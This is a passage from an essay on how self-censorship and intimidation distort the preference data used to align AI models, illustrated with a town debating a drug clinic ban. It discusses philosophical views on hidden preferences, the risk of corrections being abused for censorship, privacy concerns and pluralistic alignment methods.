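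Harsanyi also wanted to exclude choices that people make rashly or in great excitement. *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (Heath, 1988) objected that this made the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Excluding antisocial preferences raises a similar worry, because somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial. A supporter of the ban might call it antisocial to bring drug users to the high street, while an opponent might call the ban itself cruel. Harsanyi's rule handles sadism well but gives little help with the political disputes in which people most often censor themselves.

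The political theorist Robert Goodin looked for grounds that depend less on an outsider's judgement. In a paper on "laundering preferences", which Elster discusses, he argued that one of a person's preferences can justifiably be ignored because of her other preferences. If someone feels contempt for drug users but wishes she didn't, ignoring the contempt respects what she wants overall. People may also agree to give up their wish to meddle in each other's lives if everyone else does too.

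One possible test, based on Goodin's argument, is whether a person who hides a view would want it to count if that carried no risk. The teacher would, but a neighbour who is ashamed of his contempt might not. A list experiment cannot tell the two apart, because both hide their view when asked directly. A developer who corrects for sensitivity bias may therefore restore both a frightened minority's opinion and a prejudice that people are trying to outgrow. An anonymous survey could separate these cases by also asking respondents whether they want their view to count in public decisions.

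Goodin preferred to exclude degrading wishes from a decision at the start, rather than count them and rely on rights to block the result. He thought that counting them already disrespected their targets. For AI training, it seems better to keep such wishes in the data and block harmful results, because the AI also learns what the world is like from the same data. If developers deleted all hostility towards the clinic's patients, the AI would give bad advice about their safety. The AI can be trained on data showing that a tenth of the town despises the patients and still refuse to write an abusive leaflet about them.

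### What an audience does to an opinion

A public statement can also be better considered than a private one. Elster argued that it is hard to defend a policy in public debate by saying "it is good for me", so speakers have to appeal to the common good. They may not mean it at first, but audiences expect them to be consistent, and people tend to end up believing what they keep saying. He later called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

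John Stuart Mill made a similar case for open voting in 1861. He thought voters had a duty to consider the public interest and should vote where others could criticise them. He accepted secrecy where a powerful few could coerce the many, but believed this danger was fading in Britain. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived Mill's argument in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), which distinguishes votes that express what people would like from votes that express their judgement. A resident might want the clinic gone because its visitors take his parking space, yet judge that the town needs it. If he defends the clinic in public and opposes it in a secret survey, the public answer may be the one he has thought about more.

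The evidence on whether audiences improve arguments is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one study in which activists spoke more about justice among themselves and more about their own interests in public. In another, Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. But lobbyists' clients may expect to see them fight, so this result might not apply to neighbours in an online group. Publicity can also discourage disagreement. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that experts on central bank boards were less likely to dissent when the bank published a record of their meetings. James Madison defended the secrecy of the convention that drafted the US constitution, arguing that it let delegates change their minds without looking inconsistent.

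Elster's mechanism also depends on the audience. A public that dislikes selfishness may lead people to make better arguments, but strangers who post fabricated photographs of their opponents only teach people which side is safe to take. People can also sometimes make considered judgements without an audience. Researchers can ask them in an anonymous survey what would be best for the town, and why, separately from what they themselves would like. That answers much of the case for public preferences, though some people probably think harder when they have to defend their answer to others.

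### When pressure changes what people want

Correcting for fear assumes that people still hold their original preferences. But an opponent of the ban who thinks it inevitable may persuade herself that the clinic never helped anyone. Her public and private answers then agree, so an anonymous survey shows no difference to correct. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for one that has shifted to fit what seems possible. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) includes such preferences among the reasons why giving people what they prefer may not make them better off.

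People may also change their minds just because they see which way the majority is going. Elster thought this could happen even with a secret ballot, and said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous.

An AI could try to serve the preferences the resident would have had without the pressure, but nobody can observe those. Everyone's preferences are also shaped by their past, and Elster admitted that he could not give a positive definition of preferences that are truly a person's own. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge suggests looking to "enlightened preferences", meaning what people would want if they had all the information, including about each other.

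These are hypothetical too, but researchers can test part of the idea. They could tell a random half of the residents what similar clinics had achieved elsewhere, then ask everyone again in private. Telling people what their neighbours privately think would be a less clean test, because they might follow the new majority. If the group told about the clinics changed its mind, its earlier view had rested partly on a lack of information. If nobody changed their mind, the AI would have little reason to second-guess them. If a developer could overrule a settled preference because pressure may once have shaped it, it could overrule almost any opinion.

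### Who controls the correction?

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should correct for psychological effects in human feedback at all. For example, people can become indecisive when a choice has moral consequences, as in a study of who should receive a donated kidney. Developers who correct for such effects assume that the effects obscure people's "true" values. The researchers question whether such values "correspond to anything real in the world", but they reach no conclusion.

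The answer probably depends on what influences the preferences people state. When the influence is fear, what a person says when nobody can punish them is a reasonable candidate for their true value, and researchers can try to create those conditions. Other influences offer no such candidate. For example, a treatment sounds better when described by its survival rate than by its death rate, but neither wording is the obvious one to use for finding people's real view.

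Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether someone could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. This would be easy, because a developer could make either side look like the majority in the same set of posts by changing the assumption about how much more often one side posts. A company could also dismiss critical ratings by claiming that activists had pressured the raters, and a government could say the same about its opponents.

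Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for making AI safe already serve censors. The same techniques can remove mentions of a massacre from training text, train a model to prefer the official view, or block a critical answer as the model generates it. They cite press reports that Chinese regulators make developers test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A correction for hidden preferences would give censors another tool and a respectable reason for replacing what people said.

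Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that censors have other methods, such as banning foreign models. But a ban is public, whereas very few people can see that a company has given some ratings less weight. They do not want alignment research to stop, but they call for developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and for standard tests of political bias and suppressed information. They also want enough competition to give users a choice of models.

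Leaving the record uncorrected is not neutral either, because it preserves whatever effect the intimidation had. Developers could make abuse easier to detect by publishing the original figures beside the corrected ones, choosing their assumptions before they see the result, and applying the same rule to both sides. But these safeguards would do little where the government controls the correction.

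### Exposing the people who hid

A system that infers hidden views could identify the people who hold them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in a dictatorship secretly oppose the government, and an AI searches everyone's writing for signs of opposition. If it flags 80% of the opponents and 10% of everyone else, its list will contain 80 opponents and 90 other people. The police might question all 170. Once people learned of this, all 1,000 would have a reason to write less, and the public record would become even less reliable.

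One reply is that developers should correct only group totals and never guess what individuals privately think. If an anonymous survey found that 40% of a population holds a view, they could adjust the model's picture of that population without trying to identify who holds it. The data rarely support conclusions about individuals anyway.

Totals can still expose people in small or nearly unanimous groups. If a survey finds that 38 of a school's 40 teachers privately oppose the head, the head can be almost sure that any one of them does. Comparing two totals can also reveal one person's answer. If 8 of 20 employees hold a view, and 9 of 21 hold it after a newcomer joins, and nobody has changed their mind, the newcomer holds it. Developers can reduce these risks by reporting only on large groups and adding random noise to the totals. But noise would not stop a government from punishing a whole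 region that the totals showed to be disloyal. In some places, the safest policy may be not to collect such data.

In private conversations, however, a chatbot would do better to go by what a user asks for than to tell her what it thinks she secretly believes. A wrong guess would be insulting, and even a correct one would be intrusive.

Publishing totals can also help people who hide their views. In Morales and Samahita's experiment, Americans who learned that most others were willing to speak became slightly more willing themselves.

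### Three kinds of pluralism and how each goes wrong

Hidden preferences cause a different problem for each of the three approaches in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. The approaches are presenting the range of reasonable answers, taking on a chosen viewpoint, and matching a population.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people is discussing the clinic. In private, 450 want the ban, 400 want the clinic to stay, and 150 want to move it to the hospital grounds. In the online group, 160 people sincerely support the ban and 40 others support it out of fear. Another 50 defend the clinic, nearly all of them campaigners who want to legalise every drug. Nobody suggests moving it, because both sides attack anyone who proposes a compromise. An AI that learned from these 250 posts would make the following mistakes:

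| Approach | What the AI gets wrong | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range of reasonable answers | Leaves out moving the clinic | One person who explains the idea |
| Take on a chosen viewpoint | Makes everyone who wants to keep the clinic sound like a legalisation campaigner | Candid accounts from a variety of people who want to keep it |
| Match the population | Supports the ban 80% of the time instead of 45% | An accurate count of private opinion |

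A missing viewpoint is the easiest of these mistakes to fix, because someone only has to find it once. In a random sample of 20 residents, the chance that at least one wants to move the clinic is 96%. If half the people with that view hid it even in an anonymous survey, the chance of finding it would fall to 79%, but asking 40 residents would bring it back to 96%. A capable model might also suggest the compromise on its own, and then nobody would have to risk proposing it.

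A larger sample does not correct the error that self-censorship causes. If 15% of people want to move the clinic and half of them hide that view, the survey will put their share at about 7.5%, whether it reaches 40 people or 40,000.

To represent a viewpoint fairly, a developer needs to know how ordinary people who hold it would explain it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes methods that adapt a model to a group or user from very little information. If that information comes from the few people brave enough to post, the model will attribute their reasons to everyone else who shares their view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model can similarly fall back on stereotypes when developers define a group too broadly.

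Presenting a range of views loses its advantage if developers decide which views to include by counting their supporters. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They mention a minimum level of support as one way to draw the line, but a 10% minimum would exclude the compromise, given its survey figure of 7.5%. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a system in which simulated voters choose, say, three typical answers for a chatbot to list. A view that people hide could get too few votes in that system too. Developers can avoid this by also including views based on the strength of the arguments for them, but that could give fringe ideas too much prominence. Sorensen and colleagues' remedy is to show how much support each answer has, which would again require correct numbers.

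Models that present a range of views are getting easier to build. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system used several models of different communities and another to merge their answers. Developers still have to decide which views to include.

A model that matches a population's opinions in the correct proportions can also cause trouble, because it will often voice common opinions, even harmful ones. If developers matched it to private opinion, it would express contempt for the clinic's patients as often as residents felt it. That might suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but not a patient who asks the chatbot where to get help.

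### Recent attempts to hear more people

Some recent projects collect more than a choice between two answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of participants, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But among those who wanted truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. Some participants also requested safety restrictions, while others rejected them.

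Answers like these are useful for finding viewpoints and the reasons behind them. Open questions let people raise views that no researcher thought of, but don't make those views any safer to raise. The percentages are less reliable. Participants wrote about 40 words on average, so many probably left out things they cared about. Two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

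Combining answers from different countries can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, in which people from several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

AI-mediated deliberation goes further by helping people write a joint statement. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that free and rational discussion should lead to agreement. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predictions to choose one. The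 members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together.

People who write to a machine don't have to contradict a neighbour face to face, but whoever runs the system can read every opinion. In a group of five, a member who sees an unusual objection in the joint statement also has only four people to suspect. It is also unclear why the participants' views converged. One of Elster's objections to Habermas was that people might agree out of conformity rather than because they heard good arguments, and some participants may have gone along with a statement because it was well written. The DeepMind team found that successful statements made room for dissent, but in the test of AI summaries described earlier, every model represented minority opinions less well.

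Li warns that participatory methods could deepen existing inequalities, because they work best where communities already have the institutions to run them. People who are afraid to speak are at a further disadvantage because they may not take part at all. None of these projects seems to have varied who could see people's answers, so we can't tell from them how many participants held back. Researchers studying AI-mediated deliberation could ask half of their groups to take part under their own names and the other half anonymously, then compare the opinions they submit.

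### Three ways to answer a contested question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the town thinks of the clinic ban. Its developer could choose between three policies:

| Policy | Answer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stated distribution | 80% support the ban | Passes on the effects of intimidation |
| Use a corrected estimate | About 45% support it | Depends on whoever made the correction |
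| Show a range and say that it is uncertain | Between 37% and 80% support it | May be too vague to help |

The corrected estimate could come from an anonymous survey. With 400 honest, representative respondents, the margin of error would be about five points either way. Without such a survey, the developer would have to adjust the estimate from the posts using assumptions about who stays silent, and an exact figure would look more certain than it was.

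To get this range, the developer assumed that supporters of the ban post one to three times as often as everyone else, and that up to a fifth of the posts for the ban are insincere. If the developer had treated every post as sincere, the range would have been 57% to 80%, which excludes the true figure of 45% and wrongly implies that a majority supports the ban.

The best policy depends on what the user wants to know. A journalist who asks what people are saying in the group needs the stated distribution, clearly labelled as a description of posts. Somebody forecasting a secret ballot needs the corrected estimate. A councillor deciding on the ban needs to know how uncertain the figures are and what each side argues, because neither a public nor a private majority settles whether closing the clinic would be fair to its patients.

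People who lose a vote often claim to speak for a silent majority, and a chatbot would encourage them if it added "many people may be hiding their views" to every poll. Developers should widen the range around a poll result only where they have evidence of pressure, such as threats, arrests or a gap between public and private answers. In open societies that gap is modest on most of the topics researchers have tested, so a good anonymous poll with its usual margin of error will often be enough.

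When there is evidence of pressure, the chatbot can report both public and private opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a precedent from late 18th-century Poland, where the Permanent Council held an open vote and then a secret one on the same question. In the town's case, the chatbot could say that most posts in the online group support the ban, that an anonymous survey found no majority for it, and that opponents of the ban have received threats.
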